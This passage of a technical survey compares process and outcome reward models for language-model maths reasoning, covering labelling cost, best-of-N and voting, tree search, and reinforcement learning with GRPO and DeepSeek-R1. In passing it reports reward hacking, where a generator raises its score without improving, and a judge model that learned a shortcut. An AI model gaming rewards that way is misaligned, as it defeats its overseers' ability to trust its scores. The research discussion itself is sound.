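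Soft labels keep more of the information in the rollouts than hard labels do. Luo and colleagues trained PRMs on each kind, and the soft-label model classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for the hard-label model. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference when they used the two kinds of PRM to choose among solutions. Errors on individual steps probably matter less when a PRM chooses among whole solutions than when it is tested on each step.

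### Cheaper ways to label steps

Luo and colleagues' method, OmegaPRM, reduces compute by looking only for the first error. It cuts a wrong solution at its midpoint and runs eight rollouts from there. If any rollout reaches the right answer, the method treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. An eight-step solution needs three cuts, compared with seven if every step is checked. If the first error is equally likely to be at any step, the rollouts total 12 solution-lengths on average instead of 28. The search depends on the rollouts correctly showing whether the first half is sound, and a single lucky recovery after a wrong step sends it into the wrong half.

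Most of the reduction in compute comes from reusing rollouts. Each rollout is a new solution that shares its opening with others, so Luo and colleagues store them all in a tree and start further searches from them. They favour rollouts that fail from a point where most others succeed, which automates OpenAI's preference for convincing wrong answers. With the same compute, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, 75 times as many as the 200,000 from running rollouts at every step.

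Accuracy rose much less than the number of labels. Luo and colleagues trained a PRM on 1.5 million labels, a random tenth of their total, and used it to weight votes among 64 solutions. On MATH-500, Google's Gemini Pro got 69.4% right with this PRM, compared with 67.2% both with a PRM trained on labels from rollouts at every step and with majority voting. The smaller Gemma 2 27B got 58.2% with Luo and colleagues' PRM, 55.2% with the other PRM and 54.7% with majority voting. The lead over the other PRM is 11 to 15 problems out of 500. Labels from one tree overlap, so 75 times as many labels are not 75 times as useful.

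*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* describes a method that needs no rollouts. It asks how much a step shifts a model's probabilities towards the correct answer A and away from M wrong answers Ã₁ to Ã_M:

score of step i = [log p(A | q, sᵢ) − log p(A | q)] − (1/M) × Σₘ [log p(Ãₘ | q, sᵢ) − log p(Ãₘ | q)]

Here p(A | q, sᵢ) is the model's probability for answer A given problem q and step sᵢ. If a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of a single wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.1, it scores log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. A step that doubles both probabilities scores 0. Using both brackets, the resulting PRM scored 0.765 at ranking sound steps above unsound ones, where guessing gives 0.5. Using only the first bracket, which leaves out the wrong answers, it scored 0.419.

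Compared with eight rollouts per step on the same solutions, the method cut labelling time by 84% and generated tokens by 98%. A PRM trained on its labels scored 34.6 on ProcessBench, while one trained on the rollout labels scored 27.7. A variant that uses rollouts only for the first step, where the contrastive score is noisiest, saved 70% of the labelling time, and its PRM scored 36.8. In the earlier example, an 84% saving would reduce labelling from 28 solution-lengths to about 4.5, so an ORM given the same labelling time could have five or six times as many solutions instead of 29 times as many.

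Duan and colleagues reduce a different kind of compute, the tokens generated by a judge model. Their method, ActPRM, requests labels only for solutions the PRM is unsure about. The judge is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that reads each solution and assesses its steps, so the labels don't depend on whether a completer can finish the problem. Besides halving the labelling budget, as described earlier, they applied the method to more than a million unlabelled solutions and kept about 60% of them. They report a ProcessBench score of 75.0. They estimate that labelling took roughly a billion generated tokens, about 6% of the number used for one rival PRM that scored 1.5 points lower and 20% of the number used for another that scored 0.7 points lower.

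These savings are all relative to other ways of making step labels. The main OmegaPRM results include no ORM, and the contrastive method's savings are measured against rollouts. Neither comparison includes an ORM given the compute spent on labelling, and Math-Shepherd doesn't include one either.

### Step scores from outcome labels alone

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, come closest to a comparison that counts compute. They train a reward model only on final-answer labels, but give it a form from which step scores follow automatically, and call the result an implicit PRM. The score of a solution y is

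r(y) = β × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole text of y, π_ref(y) is the probability from a fixed copy of the model before training, and β is a constant, which they set to 0.05. Training pushes r(y) up for solutions with the right answer and down for the rest.

A language model computes the probability of a text as a product over its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum. The part of the sum up to the end of step t, called qₜ, is a score for the unfinished solution, and the reward for step t is qₜ − qₜ₋₁. Yuan and colleagues prove that this partial score satisfies

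qₜ = β × log E[ exp( r(y) / β ) ]

where E is the average over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution from step t. The proof takes two lines. For any ending, exp(r(y)/β) equals exp(qₜ/β) times the ratio of the ending's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. Averaging that ratio over endings drawn from π_ref gives exactly 1, because the probabilities under π add up to 1.

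For example, let β be 1, and suppose the trained model gives step 1 a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.4. From there, the reference model reaches the right or wrong solution with probability 0.5 each, and the trained model with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The right solution scores log(1.5 × 1.6) = 0.88 and the wrong one log(1.5 × 0.4) = −0.51. The formula gives a partial score of log 1.5 = 0.41 after step 1, without any rollouts. This lies between the plain average of the two scores, 0.18, and the higher one, 0.88. Yuan and colleagues show that qₜ always lies between the average and the maximum, and that a large β moves it towards the average, as in a soft label, while a small β moves it towards the maximum, as in a hard label.

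The identity holds for any model π, even a badly trained one, so it shows that the step scores agree with the model's own score for the whole solution, but not that either is correct. The average is over the reference model's endings, so the partial score, like a Monte Carlo label, predicts the success of that one model.

Yuan and colleagues trained implicit PRMs with four loss functions on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each, and re-implemented Math-Shepherd on the same solutions. They used each reward model to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three generators on MATH-500, and averaged the accuracy over the nine combinations. The implicit PRMs averaged 50.4%, 49.4%, 48.4% and 45.7%, depending on the loss function, and Math-Shepherd averaged 47.8%. The unchanged starting model, with its own probabilities as the score, averaged 45.8%.

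The compute count covers data collection and training, in floating-point operations. Math-Shepherd needed about 38.8 times as much as the implicit PRM with a cross-entropy loss, which averaged 48.4%. The abstract describes this as "less than 1/38 of the training data", but both models learned from the same solutions. The formula above gives 36 solution-lengths of rollouts for ten steps, so the measured figure is plausible if sampling accounts for most of the compute. The cross-entropy version's 0.6-point lead is about three problems out of 500 and is best treated as a tie. The best version's 2.6-point lead is more substantial, though it is the best of four.

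Equal performance with a thirty-ninth of the compute favours outcome supervision. The saving is smaller when the model is in use, because scoring a solution requires running both π and the reference model. With an ordinary reward model, best-of-N used 67% as much total compute as with the implicit PRM for the generator that needed the least compute, and 91% as much for a 70-billion-parameter generator. Yuan and colleagues found that they could often leave out the reference model with little or no loss.

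Yuan and colleagues then trained their best implicit PRM further on Math-Shepherd's step labels, raising its reward for steps labelled good and lowering it for the others. The average went from 50.4% to 50.1%. (These are the means of the nine results in each row; the printed averages are 49.3% and 49.2%.) They warn against concluding that step labels don't help in general, because their labels were noisy and their training method may not have been the best. The result fits the idea that rollout labels add little to the outcome labels they come from, at least for choosing among solutions.

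### A judge that learns steps from its verdicts

The matched-data experiments of Fan and colleagues (September 2026) show a different result for finding errors. Every reward model in the next table has four billion parameters. The first score is on ProcessBench, and the second is the average accuracy on five maths test sets when the reward model chooses among eight solutions. On the second measure, majority voting gets 67.8%, and a perfect chooser would get 78.1%.

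| Reward model | Training labels | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCAN* | Rollouts | 61.7 | 69.2 |
| Implicit PRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 | 68.8 |
| Instruct model as judge | None | 63.8 | 71.6 |
| Same, after TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 | 72.8 |
| Thinking model as judge | None | 60.3 | 72.8 |
| Same, after TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 | 73.3 |

Models trained on rollout labels and outcome labels are nearly equal at choosing answers, but the rollout-trained model is 20 points better at locating errors. TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), described earlier, rewards a judge only for its verdict on the final answer. The judge writes several responses to every solution, and training strengthens all the tokens in the responses that beat the group's average reward. The judge's step labels improve only because responses with careful step checks tend to reach the right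 verdict.

Fan and colleagues checked whether the judge had improved only because it had become better at maths. They trained the same instruct model to solve problems by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. They also had two annotators read the instruct judge's output on 60 solutions. The judge found the first error in 47 of them, and its explanation was accurate in 38 of those.

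The weaker model mentioned earlier, which got worse at locating errors while its verdicts improved, was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not been trained in long reasoning. A version trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures. Fan and colleagues suspect that the weaker model learned a shortcut for telling that a solution was wrong without working out where. They suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter, which can be detected without step labels. This helped in their experiments, but the weaker model's failure means that a rising verdict score alone is not evidence that a judge is checking steps.

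The comparison of 3,200 labelled solutions with 197,000 also leaves out compute. The judge must write a response for every solution it assesses, both in training and in use, and in one of the TIPS experiments these responses averaged about 1,800 tokens. For the thinking model, training the judge raised best-of-8 accuracy by half a point.

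## Equal compute at test time: voting, best-of-N and step-by-step search

Labelling and training use compute once, but choosing among solutions uses it on every new problem. Most of the studies so far compared majority voting and best-of-N on the same number of solutions, but best-of-N uses more compute because it also has to score them.

### What best-of-N costs

For a single problem,

cost of best-of-N = N × (G + V)

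N is the number of solutions, G is the compute needed to write one, and V is the compute the reward model needs to score it. Majority voting takes only N × G, because counting answers needs almost no compute. G grows with the size of the generator and the length of its solutions, and V grows with the size of the reward model and the amount of text it processes. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, estimate that a model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. Reading a token takes about as many, because the text passes through the same layers.

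If the generator and the reward model each have 7 billion parameters and a solution is 500 tokens long, generating the solution takes 2 × 7 billion × 500, or 7 trillion operations. Scoring it with one pass through the reward model takes about 7 trillion more. Best-of-500 then uses 7,000 trillion operations, enough to generate 1,000 solutions, so a fair comparison is with a majority vote over about 1,000 samples. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the vote would need 5,500 samples.

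These figures count arithmetic operations, not machine time. A model writes tokens one at a time but can read a whole solution in parallel, so reading a solution usually takes less machine time than writing it.

In the 2023 OpenAI study, the process reward model (PRM) and the outcome reward model (ORM) each read a solution once, and the PRM produced all its step scores in that pass. Both started from the same base model, so scoring a solution took the same compute for each, and test-time compute can't explain the gap between them.

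The study compared the PRM's best-of-1,860 with a vote over 1,860 solutions, although the PRM's method used about as much compute as a vote over 3,720. The extra votes might not have changed much, because Singhi and colleagues found that voting with an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH stopped improving at about 128 solutions. If voting levelled off similarly for OpenAI's generator, most of the PRM's 8.6-point lead would remain.

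The correction matters more when N is small. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) used a generator and a PRM of 7 billion parameters each on 23 maths benchmarks. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, and a vote over the same eight solutions averaged 71.4%. Equal compute would have allowed a vote over 16 solutions. Voting accuracy is usually still rising at that point, so the 1.3-point lead could easily disappear.

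A small reward model avoids most of this compute. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained one with 1.5 billion parameters on final-answer labels and used it to score solutions from a 32-billion-parameter generator. It read only the final write-up, not the long reasoning before it. Scoring 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025, a hard competition for American high-school students, added 2% to the compute used to write them. The next table gives the percentage of problems solved with 32 solutions per problem. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

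| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Score-weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic vote | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The pessimistic vote picks the answer with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty, which is larger for answers that fewer solutions reached. Plain best-of-32 did worse than voting on three of the four test sets, although it used slightly more compute. Montgomery and colleagues attribute this to wrong solutions that received very high scores.

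Both hybrid votes beat plain voting on every set, but by small margins. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 2.5-point lead there amounts to less than one problem. The study's error ranges of about half a point reflect variation in the sampled solutions, and a different set of problems could change the results much more.

### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

A generative verifier is a language model that writes an assessment of a solution before it gives a verdict. It can assess the same solution several times and average the verdicts. If the verifier is as large as the generator, and writing one solution counts as one unit of compute, the cost is

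N × (1 + λM)

M is the number of assessments per solution, and λ is the length of an assessment relative to a solution. If λ = 2 and M = 32, generating and assessing each solution takes 65 units of compute, where one unit is the compute needed to generate a solution. Singhi and colleagues found that a verifier making 32 assessments per solution could match voting with a quarter as many solutions. But generating and assessing 16 solutions would then take 1,040 units, compared with 64 units for voting over 64 solutions.

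The team's main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. They fine-tuned the same model as a verifier, using assessments that GPT-4o wrote with access to the reference solutions. They kept only the assessments whose verdict agreed with the final-answer check. They then tried up to 256 solutions and 32 assessments and plotted accuracy against total compute. The table gives the results for this and other set-ups, where "prompted" verifiers had no special training.

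| Generator | Verifier | Problems | Compute needed to match voting | Best reported gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompted | GPQA | Not given | 2.5% | 256× |
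| QwQ-32B | Prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Voting is therefore the better use of a small compute budget in every set-up, and verification becomes worthwhile only after voting has levelled off. The exact crossover points are less certain, because 3.8% of 128 problems is about five problems, and 2.5% of the 64 GPQA problems is fewer than two. The gain on AIME 2024 is large enough to be convincing, and verification also helped most on the hardest MATH problems, by up to 30% relative to voting.

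Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget C between solutions and assessments. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57, and the best number of assessments per solution grew as C^0.39. With 16 times the budget, the best split therefore has about five times as many solutions, each assessed about three times as often.

The study covers only outcome-style verification. The verifiers often worked through a solution step by step, but each assessment ended in one verdict on the whole solution. Singhi and colleagues left out step scoring and tree search because these need high-quality step-level training data. Their results therefore can't show whether an ORM or a PRM makes better use of compute, though a PRM that writes out its checks would also spend compute on them. Fan and colleagues' judge, described earlier, wrote about 1,800 tokens per response in one experiment. If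 a solution were 600 tokens long and the two models were the same size, best-of-8 with one judge response per solution would use as much compute as a vote over 32 solutions.

Montgomery and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on AIME 2025 with Heimdall, a generative verifier trained from the 32-billion-parameter generator. Having Heimdall assess each of 32 solutions once took over 50% more compute than writing them, and about 76 times as much as scoring them with the small reward model. The hybrid votes beat Heimdall at compute budgets up to about what it takes to write 35 solutions. Above that, Heimdall with two assessments per solution did better.

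A larger verification budget doesn't always give higher accuracy, even among generative methods. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compares three of them on AIME problems. A judge that looked at solutions one by one reached 83.3%. A method that compared solutions in pairs reached 86.0% with three times the judge's verification budget, while the study's new verifier reached 90.0% with twice the judge's budget. The study also uses this verifier to score individual actions, but on different tasks, so it does not directly compare scoring solutions with scoring actions.

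### Dropping bad solutions early

Best-of-N generates every solution in full, including those that go wrong at the first step. Step-by-step search scores unfinished solutions and abandons the weak ones. In solution B to the pencil problem, the error comes at step 3 of 5. A search guided by a good PRM would abandon the solution there and use the other two steps on a sound one. This is the main test-time saving that supporters of PRMs claim.

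The usual form of step-by-step search is beam search. It keeps b unfinished solutions, samples K/b possible next steps for each, scores all K results, keeps the best b, and repeats. Each round generates K steps, so a complete search generates about as much text as K full solutions. At equal K, its benefit therefore has to come from a higher share of correct solutions among the K it finishes with.

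Scoring can also take more compute. If the process reward model (PRM) stores its computations for the earlier text, it reads each step only once. If it instead rereads the solution so far after each of T steps, it reads (T + 1)/2 times the solution's length per candidate, or 4.5 times for eight steps. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) proposes running a fast rule-based check first, so that the PRM scores only the steps that pass. If the check rejects 30% of steps, the PRM's scoring compute falls by 30%, though this figure is calculated, not measured.

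An outcome-trained model can guide the same search, because its score for an unfinished solution is a forecast of that solution's success. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that this forecast is a better guide than step correctness, because a search should choose partial solutions by where they are likely to lead. Step 3 of solution C falsely gives each class 9 pencils, so a search guided by a PRM should drop the solution there. A search guided by their outcome value model (OVM) might keep it, because the right answer is still easy to reach.

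The difference is clearest in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 4, 10 and 10, one solution is (10 × 10 − 4) / 4. Starting with 10 + 10 = 20 is correct arithmetic, so a PRM that checks only correctness would approve the step, even though 20, 4 and 4 can't make 24.

Yu and colleagues tested the OVM on this game and on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 generator. Each reward model was the same size as the generator.

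| Method | GSM8K, 20 samples | GSM8K, 100 samples | Game of 24, 20 samples | Game of 24, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 53.3 | 57.4 | 10.3 | 11.7 |
| Best-of-N with ORM | 65.5 | 71.9 | 65.3 | 95.3 |
| Best-of-N with PRM | 66.4 | 70.8 | 60.3 | 93.3 |
| Beam search with OVM | 69.0 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 98.3 |

On GSM8K, best-of-N still easily beats voting when compute is matched. Best-of-20 with the ORM uses about as much compute as a vote over 40 solutions, yet it beats a vote over 100 by eight points. Voting does badly when the generator is usually wrong, as in the Game of 24, where the generator solves 11% of problems in a single attempt.

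The OVM's lead over best-of-N comes partly from tuning. Yu and colleagues tried several beam sizes for each K and reported the best, while best-of-N has no beam size to tune. With Mistral-7B as a stronger generator and 100 samples, both methods reached 84.7% on GSM8K.

The study also comes close to comparing the two kinds of supervision in search at equal compute. The team trained the OVM and the PRMs on the same solutions with the same settings, and used them in the same search. With 20 samples on GSM8K, 65.8% of the final candidates were correct with the OVM and 65.9% with the PRM. In the Game of 24, the PRM failed to guide the search. A third model, trained on labels that marked a step as good only if it was both correct and useful for reaching the answer, reached 67.4% on GSM8K. In the Game of 24, it learned faster than the OVM, which eventually caught up.

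The two kinds of step label agreed on 98.6% of GSM8K steps but only 56.9% of Game of 24 steps, which probably explains why the PRM kept up on GSM8K and failed on the Game of 24. Monte Carlo step labels are closer to the "useful" kind, so a PRM trained on them is in effect also a value model, but it needs extra rollouts. The OVM avoids the rollouts, but Yu and colleagues warn that it may need many more solutions to train on, and they did not measure how many.

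Later comparisons give search less support. Cinquin and colleagues ran several PRM-guided searches, and none beat best-of-8. Their beam search kept four unfinished solutions and sampled six next steps for each, so it generated up to three times as much text as best-of-8. It solved 71.9% of problems, compared with 72.7% for best-of-8. An equal budget would have favoured best-of-N more. At least one of the eight solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the PRM sometimes failed to pick a correct solution that the generator had produced.

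They trace the problem to the scores of unfinished solutions. The correlation between PRM scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-N can use the later, more reliable scores, while search has to rely on the early ones. The test used only one generator and one PRM, so a better PRM might change the result. The 2022 DeepMind study, which used a different PRM, also got worse results by choosing after every step.

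Scoring steps less often can improve accuracy for the same compute. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares beam searches that score every step with beam searches that score every two, three or four steps, and plots accuracy against the number of arithmetic operations. For a strong 7-billion-parameter generator with a small verifier, scoring every step worked well on small budgets, while less frequent scoring did better on medium and large ones. A strong generator can write several sound steps in a row, so the compute is more useful for generating more candidates.

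Sampling more candidates helps only if they differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) reports that the options sampled at one step are often near-duplicates, so a search that samples the same number at every step wastes compute. Search can also be slow. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, notes that some search methods are hard to run in parallel, whereas best-of-N can generate all its solutions at once.

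### Does the PRM's lead carry over to other subjects?

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs) of equal size, so each pair used the same compute at test time. They trained the PRMs on Monte Carlo step labels for maths, but only on final labels for code and other tasks. When choosing among 64 solutions from a 9-billion-parameter generator, the PRM beat the ORM on MATH-500 at both reward model sizes, 9 and 32 billion parameters.

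Results on the other subjects were mixed. The 9-billion-parameter PRM beat its ORM on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but lost on GPQA, and the 32-billion-parameter pair showed the opposite pattern. Hou and colleagues conclude that a PRM struggles on tasks for which it had no step labels. That fits the results, but the reversal with model size may also be partly noise.

Neither comparison shows how the PRMs would do against voting at equal compute. Matching the compute would mean voting over about 128 solutions for the smaller reward models and 290 for the larger ones.

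*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of reward models on one pool of 128 solutions per problem, all generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The next table shows selected results as percentages of problems solved. Gaokao 2023 is a set of questions from the Chinese university entrance exam.

| Reward model | Type | MATH-500, N = 32 | MATH-500, N = 64 | MATH-500, N = 128 | GSM8K, N = 128 | Gaokao 2023, N = 128 |
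|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Outcome-level | 54.6 | 56.4 | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | Outcome-level | 54.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 87.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process-level | 65.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | Process-level | 66.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 89.6 | 39.3 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Process-level | 36.0 | 31.8 | 31.0 | 57.5 | 25.7 |
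| Agentic-Verifier-Qwen3-4B | Generative | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 |

On MATH-500 at N = 128, the best PRM, with a tenth of the parameters, beats the 70-billion-parameter outcome-level model by 15 points. This gap can't be credited to step labels alone. The outcome-level models were trained on preferences between whole responses rather than final-answer labels, so they are not ORMs in the sense of the 2022 and 2023 studies. Several of the PRMs also specialise in maths.

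The process-level models also differ widely from one another. EurusPRM-Stage2 gets worse as N grows, and at every N it does worse than a single random attempt, which solves about 47% of MATH-500 according to most of the study's other figures. Zhang and colleagues attribute the model to Yuan and colleagues, whose best implicit PRM beat Math-Shepherd in their own tests on other generators.

The agentic verifier scores highest on MATH-500 and Gaokao 2023 but uses by far the most compute for its size. It checks each solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the conclusion, running Python code where useful, and generates about 8,350 tokens per solution. Checking a 600-token solution takes about eight times as much arithmetic as writing it, even though the verifier has 4 billion parameters and the generator 7 billion. Best-of-128 would then take as much compute as a vote over roughly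 1,150 solutions. The study does not compare the verifier with voting.

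## Training the generator itself: step rewards in reinforcement learning

A reward model's errors matter more when it is used to train the generator by reinforcement learning than when it is used to choose among finished solutions, because training moves the generator towards whatever scores highly, including solutions that the reward model overrates. In best-of-N, the reward model only ranks solutions from a generator that was not trained on its scores.

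### Outcome, process and mixed rewards

*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, the July 2026 study of a small model on GSM8K, uses the simplest form of each reward. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a computer can check without a learned model.)

- outcome reward = 1 if the final answer matches the answer key, otherwise 0
- process reward = number of correct steps / total number of steps
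- mixed reward = λ × process reward + (1 − λ) × outcome reward

A step counts as correct if its result matches a result in GSM8K's written solution. A penalty applies when a solution has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the written solution.

The next table applies these formulas to the pencil problem, counting a result as matched if it appears anywhere in the written solution. Solutions A, B and C are those given earlier. Solution D is correct but uses a different method. It finds that there are 120 pencils and 30 pupils, that each pupil would get 120 ÷ 30 = 4 pencils if the teachers took none, that the teachers' share reduces this by 30 ÷ 30 = 1, and that 4 − 1 + 2 = 5.

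| | Outcome only | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | Process only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all steps right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: false step, wrong answer | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| C: false step, right answer | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| D: sound, different route | 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The process reward gives partial credit to B, which the outcome reward treats as a total failure. But the process reward also ranks C, which makes a false claim about 9 pencils per class, above D, which contains no error, because it rewards resemblance to one written solution, which is only a rough stand-in for correctness.

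Most of the recent experiments feed such rewards into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, GRPO samples a group of solutions and gives solution i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then makes every token of a solution more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of five solutions is right, the outcome rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of 2 for the right one and −0.5 for the others. PPO, the older method, estimates its baseline with a separate value model. That model is usually about as large as the generator and adds a lot of memory and computation, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

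GRPO learns nothing from the reward when all solutions in a group score the same, which happens often on hard problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%.

Step rewards can break these ties, but so can more samples. If a generator solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that a group contains no right answer is 77% with five samples, 44% with 16, and 19% with 32. An outcome-only run with larger groups is therefore the natural baseline for a run that spends compute on step scores.

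### What two training runs can share

Two runs can use the same problems, the same number of samples per problem and the same number of updates, and still use very different amounts of compute. One reason is length, because a reward that encourages more steps makes every sample longer. The other is scoring. If writing a solution takes G operations, training on it takes about 3G, and scoring it takes V, then

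compute per sampled solution = 4G + V

When answers are checked against a key, V is almost zero. A PRM as large as the generator makes V equal to G, so the run uses 25% more compute than an outcome-only run. One pairing in *VeriGate*, a 7-billion-parameter PRM with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, makes V 4.7G. If that PRM scored every sample, an outcome-only run could use 2.2 times as many samples for the same number of arithmetic operations. As with best-of-N, the difference in GPU time would be smaller. Total GPU time, including scoring, is therefore the best single quantity to match, though it excludes labeling data for the PRM and training it.

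### Mixed results in 2023

In the 2022 DeepMind study, ORM-based and PRM-based reinforcement learning tied. Two teams compared them again in late 2023, using PPO-style training. Wang and colleagues used their Math-Shepherd PRM to reward a generator after each step, and reported higher accuracy on GSM8K and MATH than when an ORM rewarded only the finished solution. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan and colleagues, 2023) found that PRM rewards raised accuracy on GSM8K but lowered it on MATH, and that results depended heavily on the rule for combining step scores.

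These results conflict on the harder dataset, where the 2023 OpenAI study suggests the benefit should be larger. The Math-Shepherd comparison also had the unequal sampling budget described earlier.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the turn to outcome rewards

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with outcome rewards alone. The team applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without first teaching it to imitate worked solutions. The reward was the sum of a score for accuracy and a score for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format.

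Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 32 problems with 16 solutions per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% for a single attempt, and reached 86.7% with majority voting. Compute per solution also mattered, as accuracy and solution length both jumped when the team doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at update 8,200.

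DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, whether outcome-based or process-based. It had observed that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the generator learns to raise its score without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model to keep up would take substantial compute and complicate training.

DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarises this account, the team's two further reasons were that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

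Those two reasons apply only to process supervision. Reward hacking and retraining costs apply equally to an ORM, so DeepSeek's decision would also have ruled out the ORMs of the 2022 and 2023 studies. The team chose a rule over a learned reward model, and for maths the convenient rule is to check the answer. DeepSeek was also cautious with learned rewards outside reasoning. In the last reinforcement-learning stage of the final model, R1, the team used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

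*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, compares the project's training stages with one another, so its results don't compare outcome and process rewards at equal effort. They show that outcome rewards are enough to produce strong reasoning when a team has a strong base model, millions of samples and reliable answer checks. A process reward model (PRM) given the same samples, GPU time and tuning might have done better or worse.

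Unlike R1-Zero, which learned from outcomes alone, the final R1 model began its training by imitating thousands of worked solutions, which DeepMind would have counted as process supervision. After this stage it scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, down from R1-Zero's 77.9%, a drop Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of the dataset. Further reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%. The worked solutions were mainly meant to make the reasoning readable, since R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution.

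### What the sample-size theorem assumes

Jia and colleagues call their theorem, described earlier, "a possible theoretical resolution" of the debate. It might explain why outcome rewards were enough, but how much it resolves depends on its assumptions.

A learner given only total rewards must find step rewards that add up to them, and errors in the step rewards can cancel. A learned reward might overrate step 2 by 0.3 and underrate step 5 by 0.3, and every total would still be right. The proof limits such errors when many sequences pass through the same intermediate position. Each beginning can combine with each ending, so if the total error before that position varied between sequences, some combinations would not cancel and would give wrong totals. The total error on either side of a frequently visited position must therefore be nearly constant.

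This argument needs the following conditions:

- A fixed policy collected the data in advance, each sequence independently of the others.
- The true step-reward function is among the candidates that the learner considers.
- The data cover the steps that the new policy will take. The coefficient C grows as this coverage gets worse.

In the basic version, the data must cover every policy that training might produce. A variant that treats poorly covered steps pessimistically needs data that covers only the best policy. Coverage matters because any method, including one with step labels, needs at least about C/ε² examples in the worst case to come within ε of the best policy. For outcome labels on sequences of H steps, the theorem's upper limit is about H³ × C/ε², ignoring logarithms and constants. Both bounds are proportional to C, but for ten steps the extra factor of H³ is 1,000. Jia and colleagues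 leave removing such factors to later research.

They also acknowledge that, as noted earlier, C can become as large as the sequence-level measure for language models. The improvement is greatest in settings such as robotics, where many paths lead to the same position.

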